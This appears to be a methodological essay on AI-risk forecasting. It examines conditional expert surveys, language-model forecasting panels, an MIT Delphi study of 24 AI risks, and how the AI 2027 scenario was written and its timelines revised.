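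Wave 9 asked for the first kind of answer, so its fivefold difference is not an estimate of how much danger society would avoid by slowing AI down. The true effect could be smaller or larger. For example, if rapid progress is more likely in a peaceful and well-governed world, the conditional forecasts understate the effect.

The cybercrime forecasts suggest that panelists treated the scenarios as clues. For 2026, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, and the panelists answered when 2026 was almost half over, so faster progress in the remaining months could hardly raise the whole year's losses by 24 percent. More likely, experts took "rapid by 2030" as a sign that AI was already helping criminals more than they had assumed, or they felt the rapid figure ought to be higher.

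The same problem affects Karger and colleagues' estimate of job losses. Economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 55.0 percent under rapid AI progress and 59.2 percent under slow progress. Applied to today's adult population, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They warn in a footnote that the rapid and slow worlds probably differ in more than their AI, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect. Their abstract gives the 10 million figure without that warning.

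Forecasts that assume a safeguard is in place come closer to what a policymaker needs, since a government can choose to require DNA screening. But experts can also treat a new law as a clue about what else has changed, so an organizer could describe how the law came about or ask them to assume that everything else stays the same.

### Two scenarios side by side

A forecaster who has just given a 1 percent risk for the slow scenario, and now reads about the rapid one, can see that the organizer expects a different number. She may pick a higher one to match that expectation. Part of the gap between her two answers would then come from being asked about both scenarios.

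The obvious check is to give each person one randomly chosen scenario and compare the groups. No published study of expert forecasts about AI appears to have done this. In the growth study, every participant worked through all three scenarios, and in the biological study, the experts considered 13 capabilities.

Some evidence suggests that participants don't automatically give different answers for different scenarios. Superforecasters in the growth study expected Americans' life satisfaction in 2050 to average 7.0 out of 10 in every scenario, and economists forecast 5.0 percent unemployment in 2030 under both slow and moderate progress. But it isn't obvious whether AI should raise or lower either number. Participants can easily guess that rapid progress is supposed to raise the risk of a catastrophe, so they probably feel more pressure to give a higher figure for that risk.

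Showing each person only one scenario has its own drawbacks. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people with statistical training avoided errors only when they could see both statements together, so separate groups might give less considered answers. The results would also be less precise. Suppose answers typically differ from the median by a factor of ten, which is modest for this subject. With 170 experts in each group, a measured fivefold gap could reflect a true gap of anywhere from threefold to eightfold. The study could show whether the gap is real, but not measure its size precisely.

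### Language models as the panel

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to collect the same kind of forecast from language models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard that it updates every week. Each model searches the web, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute publishes the median of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It says it uses models because they can answer a great many questions without tiring and can take account of the latest news.

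AIRO's definition of a catastrophe is close to LEAP's, so the first results can stand beside the Wave 9 medians.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO, overall | LEAP experts, overall | LEAP experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the models' overall forecast is higher than the experts' forecast assuming rapid progress. The models may assign a very high probability to rapid progress, or they may rate AI as more dangerous than experts do at any speed of progress. The models' forecasts under LEAP's three scenarios would help separate these explanations, but AIRO uses a different condition.

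The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two models must both have answered between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. The agreement among the three highest forecasts is less impressive than agreement among three people would be, since the models learn from much of the same text and read the same news. The median can also change quickly. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the median for 2050 had fallen below 5 percent by October. A change in one model's forecast could be enough to cause that.

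Harford sees one advantage in AIRO's range of questions, which starts with much smaller losses of money or life. People can observe whether those losses happen, and may learn something about the larger risks from the outcomes.

For its conditional forecasts, AIRO uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's overall ability. On 10 September, the models' median forecast was that the best score would reach 176 six months later. Each model then forecast again, assuming a higher score that it had given only a 25 percent chance of being exceeded. Across the group, this raised forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent. This effect is far smaller than the 12.5-fold difference in LEAP's Wave 9, as expected, because AIRO compares somewhat fast progress over six months with the overall forecast, while LEAP compares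 two extreme scenarios.

A numerical condition is easier to check, because everyone will know the score in March 2027 and nobody will have to vote on which scenario it resembles. If progress is fast, the institute can see whether the models' forecasts rise by as much as their conditional forecasts implied. This would work best if the institute kept running the original four models, because the ensemble replaces its members as better ones come out.

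### How well models handle conditions

Language models have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. It is less clear that this skill carries over to conditional questions. According to an Astral Codex Ten post that draws on conversations with institute researchers, the institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, as though they had partly misunderstood the task. The researchers expected gradual improvement but thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

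They also said that it doesn't work to tell a model to assume that people with very short timelines are right. The model raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies. A human panelist would make the same mistake if she raised every answer because the scenario was called "rapid".

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether seven recent models' estimates obey the law of total probability. In one type of problem, a model reads several reports about a claim, along with each source's past record. It then estimates how likely the claim is to be true, how likely one of the sources is to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if that source were careful and if it were careless. Each question goes to the model separately, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. This is in effect the one-scenario-at-a-time design that the human studies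 lack.

The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points from those implied by their other answers. By asking some questions in three wordings, Potash could separate inconsistency that varied with the wording from inconsistency that persisted. He found the persistent kind in four models, although it was small in GPT-6.1 Sol. Repeating the question and averaging the answers can reduce the first kind but not the second. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more consistent. For every model, the least consistent answers tended to be the least accurate, so an organizer could use the check to flag doubtful forecasts before any outcome is known.

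Potash measures inconsistency in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so his results can be compared with AIRO's. The worst model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a persistent inconsistency of 0.35. For a small probability, that multiplies the answer by e^0.35, or 1.42, the same as the whole effect of faster progress in AIRO. GPT-6.1 Sol's inconsistency of 0.08 multiplies it by only 1.08. None of Potash's models was in AIRO's original group, and Haiku is a small, cheap model. His problems also had true answers between 10 and 90 percent, so his results don't establish how consistent any model is at 0.47 percent.

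The models did well on his causal problems, which required a back-door adjustment. But those problems came with a complete table of counts, which reduced the task to arithmetic, and no such table exists for arms races and AI catastrophes.

Unnecessary detail can also cause errors. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found that irrelevant details in a question could increase the inconsistency of models' forecasts about stock returns tenfold. They measured inconsistency as the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Such a profit is possible only when the forecasts contradict each other. For example, someone who will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, will pay $1.10 for a certain $1. This is a reason to give a model AIRO's bare score rather than a long scenario,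 since details such as plumbing robots and prize-winning novels have little to do with the number of deaths being forecast.

The institute is testing causal forecasts directly using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how much difference the change makes, then compare that with a model's forecast.

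## The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a Delphi study with the University of Queensland in which a panel considered 24 AI risks one at a time. For 18 of them, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was above 10 percent. About half a year later, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. The two panels defined "catastrophe" very differently, which probably explains most of the gap, but the answer format and the use of averages may have widened it.

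### A hundred points and five levels

The 272 experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The number of raters therefore varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause in the five years to September 2030. A rubric defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

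| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
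| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue as they do now, with no new measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The researchers kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that this left experts free to imagine different policies. One expert included slowing AI progress, while another thought of content labels and takedowns.

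### What the experts saw between rounds

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third, experts saw histograms of the group's ratings and other people's anonymous comments, with a summary above them. The researchers' sample of the third-round feedback on severity covers the risk that AI pursues its own goals. It contains a summary written by a language model and 12 comments on the experts' reasoning. Since 125 people had claimed expertise in that risk, a few people who wrote comments may have had a large influence on the rest.

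The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Some experts still changed their answers and explained why. One had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to problems caused by AI systems interacting with each other, and switched to "highly vulnerable" after reading the comments. Another revised the severity scores for competition between AI developers after deciding that competition could lead to severe harm by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety.

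Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 percent) took part in all three rounds. When a fifth of a panel leaves, its average can change even if nobody changes their mind.

The paper doesn't report how far the severity ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback affected them. It does report how much the experts agreed at the end about who is vulnerable to each risk, with vulnerability rated from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it. Of the items with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81 percent reached consensus, compared with 14 percent of those rated "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference arises because 5 is the highest possible rating, so a median of 5 means that about half of the experts or more chose it, which already puts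 the item close to the 60 percent requirement.

The researchers set no test for consensus on severity because each expert gave a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating. They report that after three rounds, experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe.

### Eighteen risks, then five

The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual. The percentages are average probabilities of catastrophic harm.

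| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). No risk fell below 5 percent.

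The count of 18 is uncertain. The interval for false information extends below 10 percent, and the researchers warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks above or below that level. They describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. Yet they also argue that many systems of risk governance would find a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says the same of "most established" systems. The paper cites dam safety guidelines for this claim, but a dam failure is a much more definite event than reaching the top of a scale that covers ten kinds of harm.

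The effect of mitigations is also uncertain. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale for every risk. Such similar reductions could mean that experts applied a general discount because the second scenario was supposed to be safer. One participant noticed that the typical shift was about 5 percentage points and asked how much bias there was in choosing such round numbers. The researchers note that the highest-rated risks had the most room to fall, so a large drop doesn't show that a risk is easy to reduce.

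The ranking has some independent support. In a separate question without the rubric, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 percent, followed by power centralization with 24 percent, and dangerous capabilities also made the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

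### What counts as a catastrophe

LEAP defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, while the Delphi study also counts catastrophes in which nobody dies. The threshold can change forecasts a lot. LEAP's median forecast for 2050 is 2 percent for its catastrophe, but 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

The financial threshold is probably much easier to reach than the one for deaths. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. This would count as catastrophic in the study, even if society as a whole were better off.

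It is also unclear whether the money has to be lost in a single event. One commenter wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently because $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over the five years. On that reading, ordinary losses alone can make a risk catastrophic. Five years of cybercrime losses at the level reported to the FBI for 2025 would pass $100 billion, although AI is responsible for only part of them. The threshold was $10 billion in pilot tests, and the researchers raised it because some risks already did more damage than that each year. They kept $10 billion as the upper limit of "severe", so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

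Any of the ten kinds of harm can also reach the top level. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. Real harms tend to occur together, which would lower this figure. The researchers acknowledge that the same level may not be equally severe for all ten kinds, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

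The same catastrophe can also count under several of the 24 risks. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the researchers say, the harm plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". One expert gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophic harm because it leads to other dangers, such as autonomous weapons. Another asked whether to count all the harm from a biased AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. LEAP's question is narrower because it covers only catastrophes that AI directly causes.

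The study reports averages, while LEAP's 0.3 percent is a median. A minority of very high answers can pull an average far above the median, and this probably happened in the Delphi study because its experts disagreed sharply about catastrophes.

The choice of experts may have raised the figures further. The researchers note that the participants were risk specialists without a forecasting record, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated only their own areas. They also acknowledge that framing may have affected the answers, and that a catastrophe may be easier to picture from cyberattacks than from gradual social change. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a loose standard, since an estimate of 10 percent would meet it if the platforms' forecast was 1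 percent.

### A pull towards 20 percent

An equal split over five levels gives each one 20 percent, so partition dependence could have raised the probability of the top level. If an expert believes a catastrophe has a 0.3 percent chance but puts a quarter of the weight on the equal share, she answers

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 5.2 percent

The study's results limit how strong this pull can have been. If the equal share has weight *w*, the average answer can't fall below 20*w* percent, even if every expert thinks a catastrophe is impossible. With mitigations, the average for competitive dynamics was 7 percent, so *w* is at most 7/20, or 35 percent, assuming it is the same for every risk and scenario.

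Some experts may have effectively used only three levels of the scale. One gave no points to "negligible" for the devaluation of human work, because unemployed software graduates had already lost more than $10,000. Anyone who thinks losses have passed $1 million can also rule out "minor". Splitting the points equally among the remaining three levels gives each 33 percent, and the same reasoning then limits *w* to 21 percent.

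The table removes the strongest pull that is possible in each case:

| Average answer | Belief, if five levels were plausible | Belief, if three levels were plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5% (dangerous capabilities) | 22.3% | 18.4% |
| 16.6% (competitive dynamics) | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| 12.8% (false information) | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

In this simple model, the format can't account for the highest figures, but it could have raised several risks above 10 percent. Real concern must explain most of the answer for dangerous capabilities, at least by the rubric's definition of a catastrophe. For a risk just above 10 percent, the data don't show how much of the figure comes from concern and how much from the format.

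Partition dependence also doesn't explain the gap between the two panels well. A yes-or-no question has two possible answers, so an equal split gives each 50 percent, which should pull answers up more than a five-level scale does. LEAP's experts still gave a median of 0.3 percent. Filling in five boxes may encourage people to spread their points more than typing a single probability does. To find out, the researchers would have had to give a random half of the experts a different scale, such as one with a sixth level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

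### A Delphi panel of language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with language models, which makes it easy to repeat a study with new evidence or different wording. They instructed a model to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer. Each received the same evidence and gave an estimate with reasons. Another model, acting as mediator, summarized the estimates and the main arguments without identifying who had made them, and the five then revised their answers.

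No one can observe most of the quantities that Delphi panels estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on a related task with known answers. For three sets of computer security challenges, they hid one AI system's success rate at a time and had the panel estimate it from the other systems' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the systems and the challenges, as it should if the models were using that information.

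This test used only one round, so it shows that the models can make good estimates from evidence but not that feedback improves those estimates. The models also expressed uncertainty poorly, since the plausible ranges they gave contained the true rate in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the set of challenges.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies of human experts. In one, Malcolm Murray and colleagues had asked two panels how likely an attacker would be to create working malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A model can therefore agree with one human panel about as well as people agree among themselves and still differ widely from another panel. Agreement was worse for distant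 forecasts. In a study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the two models' median estimates for 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6.

A ransomware study by Steve Barrett and colleagues also measured convergence, which the study of 24 risks did not. The spread of the human experts' estimates fell by about a quarter between rounds. The experts had moved towards the group average, but they mentioned that average in their written reasons less often than the models did. Readers of a Delphi study therefore can't rely on the comments to reveal anchoring.

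Among the models, feedback reduced the average difference between specialists played by the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The difference between models given the same role barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Five roles played by one model are much less independent than five people, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence that the answer is certain. Lorenz and Fritz recommend gauging uncertainty by the spread in the first round or the disagreement between models instead.

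The ransomware study also had a wording problem. According to its briefing, 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, and the amount they pay is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. After the researchers restated the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 percent of the human median. The mismatch exposed the ambiguity only because people and models had read the briefing differently, and they would have agreed on the wrong number if both had misread it in the same way.

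## AI 2027 and experiments with stories and arguments

LEAP's panelists work with scenarios that the organizers wrote. Forecasters can also write their own scenario and publish it as the forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one such forecast, a story with dated events in which AI surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The team said its goal was predictive accuracy and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says they wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

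### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo described the process to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. It took about five people more than half a year:

1. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again.
2. When they reached 2027, they paused to play war games, in which people act out a crisis, and used the results as inspiration. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario but decided against it.
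3. At the end of December 2024 they sent a draft to outside readers, and more than 100 people commented.
4. They spent a couple of months on the comments while Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the text more engaging.

AI 2027 has two endings. The "race" ending, in which AI kills humanity, was written first. The "slowdown" ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The endings differ in what happens after AI becomes extremely capable, but both assume that it gets there fast, so neither represents doubts about that speed.

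The AI 2027 team had separate forecasts for timelines, takeoff and the goals AI systems might have, but nothing similar for politics. Kokotajlo says they asked people at Washington think tanks and in congressional offices what to expect, found that nobody knew, and went with the best guess, so JD Vance wins the 2028 election in the story. Kokotajlo isn't confident that Vance will even run, but the team presented his victory in the same way as events they had researched for months.

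### How a takeoff gets its dates

The speed of events in the story depends heavily on what the team calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, according to the excerpt that a user called Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. This includes the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. It excludes progress from adding computing power, which the team thinks accounts for about half of all progress, so a multiplier of 3 only doubles the overall pace.

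The fictional company OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. A forecaster turns multipliers into dates by estimating how long people would need to do the remaining research without AI, then dividing by the multiplier. In the team's example, 5 to 10 years of ordinary research takes 18 to 37 days at a multiplier of 100.

The result depends on how the multiplier changes along the way. Suppose there are five stages between today's AI and superintelligence, and the multiplier doubles after each one. The figures here are invented:

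| Stage | Multiplier | Time if every stage needs 1 year of ordinary research | Time if each stage needs twice as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 12 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 | 24 | 2 weeks | 4 months |
| 5 | 48 | 1 week | 4 months |
| Total | | Under 8 months | 20 months |

Progress speeds up sharply in the third column but not at all in the fourth, where each stage gets harder by the same factor as the AI gets better. A takeoff forecast of this kind therefore depends on whether the forecaster thinks AI will improve at research faster than the research gets harder. Nobody has seen a laboratory run at a multiplier of 12, so past trends provide limited help.

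For 2025 and 2026, the AI 2027 team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and they warn that the forecast is much less grounded after that. The story gives a single month for each event, and over the course of 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The team describes this pace as roughly their median guess, but they think it could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, which would mean anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

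### The most likely story and the median date

By the time *AI 2027* came out, lead author Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five possible futures would be slower.

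The median is later than the mode because AI can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive in 2035, 2060 or never. Suppose a forecaster gives 8 percent to arrival before 2027, 20 percent to 2027 itself, 16 percent to 2028, 11 percent to 2029 and the remaining 45 percent to later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total passes 50 percent. She thinks there is a 72 percent chance that AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

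A story can be too fast even if its author picks the most likely event at every step. Imagine a project with five steps, each of which independently has a 60 percent chance of taking one month and a 40 percent chance of taking four. The most likely single sequence has no delays and takes five months, but its probability is only 0.6⁵, or 8 percent. The median project has two delays and takes 11 months. There are ten ways to have two delays, each less likely than the sequence without any, but together they have a 35 percent chance. A writer who has to choose one story will tend to leave out delays that she would include if she only had to give a date.

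Each added detail also makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario contains 20 claims, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 1 percent. The AI critic Gary Marcus makes this one of his main objections in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writing that there is "some very small probability" of events going exactly as described.

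Kokotajlo agrees that this exact scenario is extremely unlikely. The same is true of every detailed story about the future, including one in which AI progress stalls. The important claim is the broad one, that AI will surpass people within a few years. It could be likely even if every particular version of it is unlikely, just as somebody usually wins a lottery in which each ticket has almost no chance. It would be a mistake to judge the broad claim by how convincing one version is.

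### What detail is good for

Kokotajlo argues that writing events down year by year forces authors to think of things they would otherwise miss. In one of the war games, players asked their superhuman AI systems to build a reliable lie detector. Governments could then ask each other's leaders whether they were keeping to a treaty, so agreements that had seemed impossible became possible. The president also used the device to test his own officials' loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team had not considered any of this before the game.

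This is a good argument for writing scenarios to find new questions, but a weaker one for trusting the resulting probabilities. Finding a new route to a crisis or a treaty makes that outcome seem more likely, and the writer may not have looked as hard for routes to the alternatives. Earlier experiments give some reason to expect this effect, because people's estimates of an event's likelihood rose when they imagined it or when a cause was added to it.

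Concrete stories also help people find out where they disagree. If two people each write a one-page scenario with dates, they can easily find where their stories diverge. They may agree about the next three years and then differ because one expects an intelligence explosion and the other expects AI to transform the economy gradually. Kokotajlo has run sessions in which people wrote scenarios in three hours and hung them on a wall in order of speed. The team hoped that others would publish enough alternatives to give readers a branching set of possible futures, but its contest attracted only about 15 entries, mostly of low quality.

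He also argues that dated claims let people hold a forecaster to account. This is true, but a story is harder to grade than it looks. In early 2026 the team calculated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data center construction, and that the speedup from AI itself was only 17 percent of what the team had predicted. The team pointed out in reply that the AI companies' revenue, which it had scored at 80 percent of the predicted level, had since passed that level. These figures can all be correct, but the overall grade depends on how much weight each measure gets, and the story doesn't specify the weights.

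A story also lacks the probabilities required by a proper scoring rule. Suppose one writer is 90 percent sure of each of her claims, and another is 40 percent sure but considers each one the best single guess. They could publish identical texts and get identical grades, but if 40 percent of the claims came true, only the second writer would be well calibrated. The team's separate forecasts can be scored with such a rule, but far more people read the story.

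Critics think the detail in *AI 2027* persuades readers more than the evidence justifies. Sun cites several, including titotal, who argued that it created a dangerous illusion of certainty given the errors in its model. Others said it hid people's power to change the outcome and used its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Kokotajlo says some readers think the team is more confident than it is, though he thinks most don't.

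AI 2027 may have misled some influential readers about its authors' timelines. Marcus writes that when Kokotajlo later gave longer timelines, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Yet the authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published. They did not add a note about this to the main page until November 2025, seven months after publication, though a prominent warning at the start would have taken little effort.

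Marcus also calls such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for AI companies, because they suggest that AGI is close. Kokotajlo similarly worries that companies will cite AI 2027 to raise money and justify cutting corners on safety. But he thinks they would find other justifications without it, and that the benefit of making the public aware of the dangers outweighs this risk.

### The authors' timelines since publication

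Over the next year and a half, the authors' forecasts moved away from 2027 and then back toward it. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the models behind the story and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to help less before coding was fully automated. The forecast dates then moved earlier, first in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and then slightly more in August.

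The table gives the medians for two milestones. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Q1 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
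| Q1 2026 update | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. All its authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

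Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-times speedup from AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. So on one measure, the effect of AI on AI research, reality went from far behind the story to ahead of it within months. That change may be partly real and partly the result of measuring the speedup differently.

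Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speedup of that size by November less than a 4 percent chance. They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, in which the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Keeping only the matching futures makes sense if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened. But a result with such a low probability under the model also suggests that the model may be wrong, and if it is, the matching futures are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions. The simpler methods offer only limited independent support, since several use figures that Anthropic reported about itself.

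Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the key data as proprietary. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

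The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasts are too fast, based on data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. This suggests that progress on tests may overstate progress on ordinary work, and a superhuman researcher would have to do both well-specified tasks and ordinary work. The data doesn't directly contradict METR's findings, because METR studied another company and relied on tests with well-specified tasks.

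### Arguments shown to the public

Experiments could test the critics' claim that stories persuade people more than their evidence justifies. The two most relevant experiments used something simpler than a story. AI Impacts showed about 570 people arguments for AI risk and asked how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. The results come from *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. A language model wrote the summary from a post by Katja Grace, so its exact figures may be wrong. Grace calls the project "a casual little survey of the American public".

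When participants saw counterarguments beside the arguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. Without counterarguments, they were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, and the average increase was 1.3 percent, presumably meaning percentage points. That is a small average effect for an argument that humanity might be destroyed, but some people may have changed their estimates much more. The average would be the same if one person in ten had gone up by 13 points and the rest had not moved.

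Support theory predicts the effect of the counterarguments, since spelling out the reasons against a catastrophe adds support to the alternative. Participants could also have learned something new, if they had never heard those reasons. Either way, an organizer who gives a panel only the case for danger should expect higher answers than one who gives both sides. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* wouldn't provide this balance on timing, because it branches off only after the rapid progress has happened.

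Participants answered with a slider, a text box or a set of buttons, and the format affected both their first estimates and how much they later revised them. One plausible explanation is that buttons force people to pick the nearest value on offer, which may hide small changes of mind. A reader comparing a survey that used buttons with one that used a slider could easily mistake the effect of the format for a difference in how persuasive the arguments were.

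The 1.3-point rise is smaller than some effects of wording alone, such as the higher answers AI researchers gave when the extinction question specified a loss of human control. The comparison is loose because the samples and questions differ, but it offers little evidence that a short argument is unusually effective at changing people's estimates.

### Dates shown to the public

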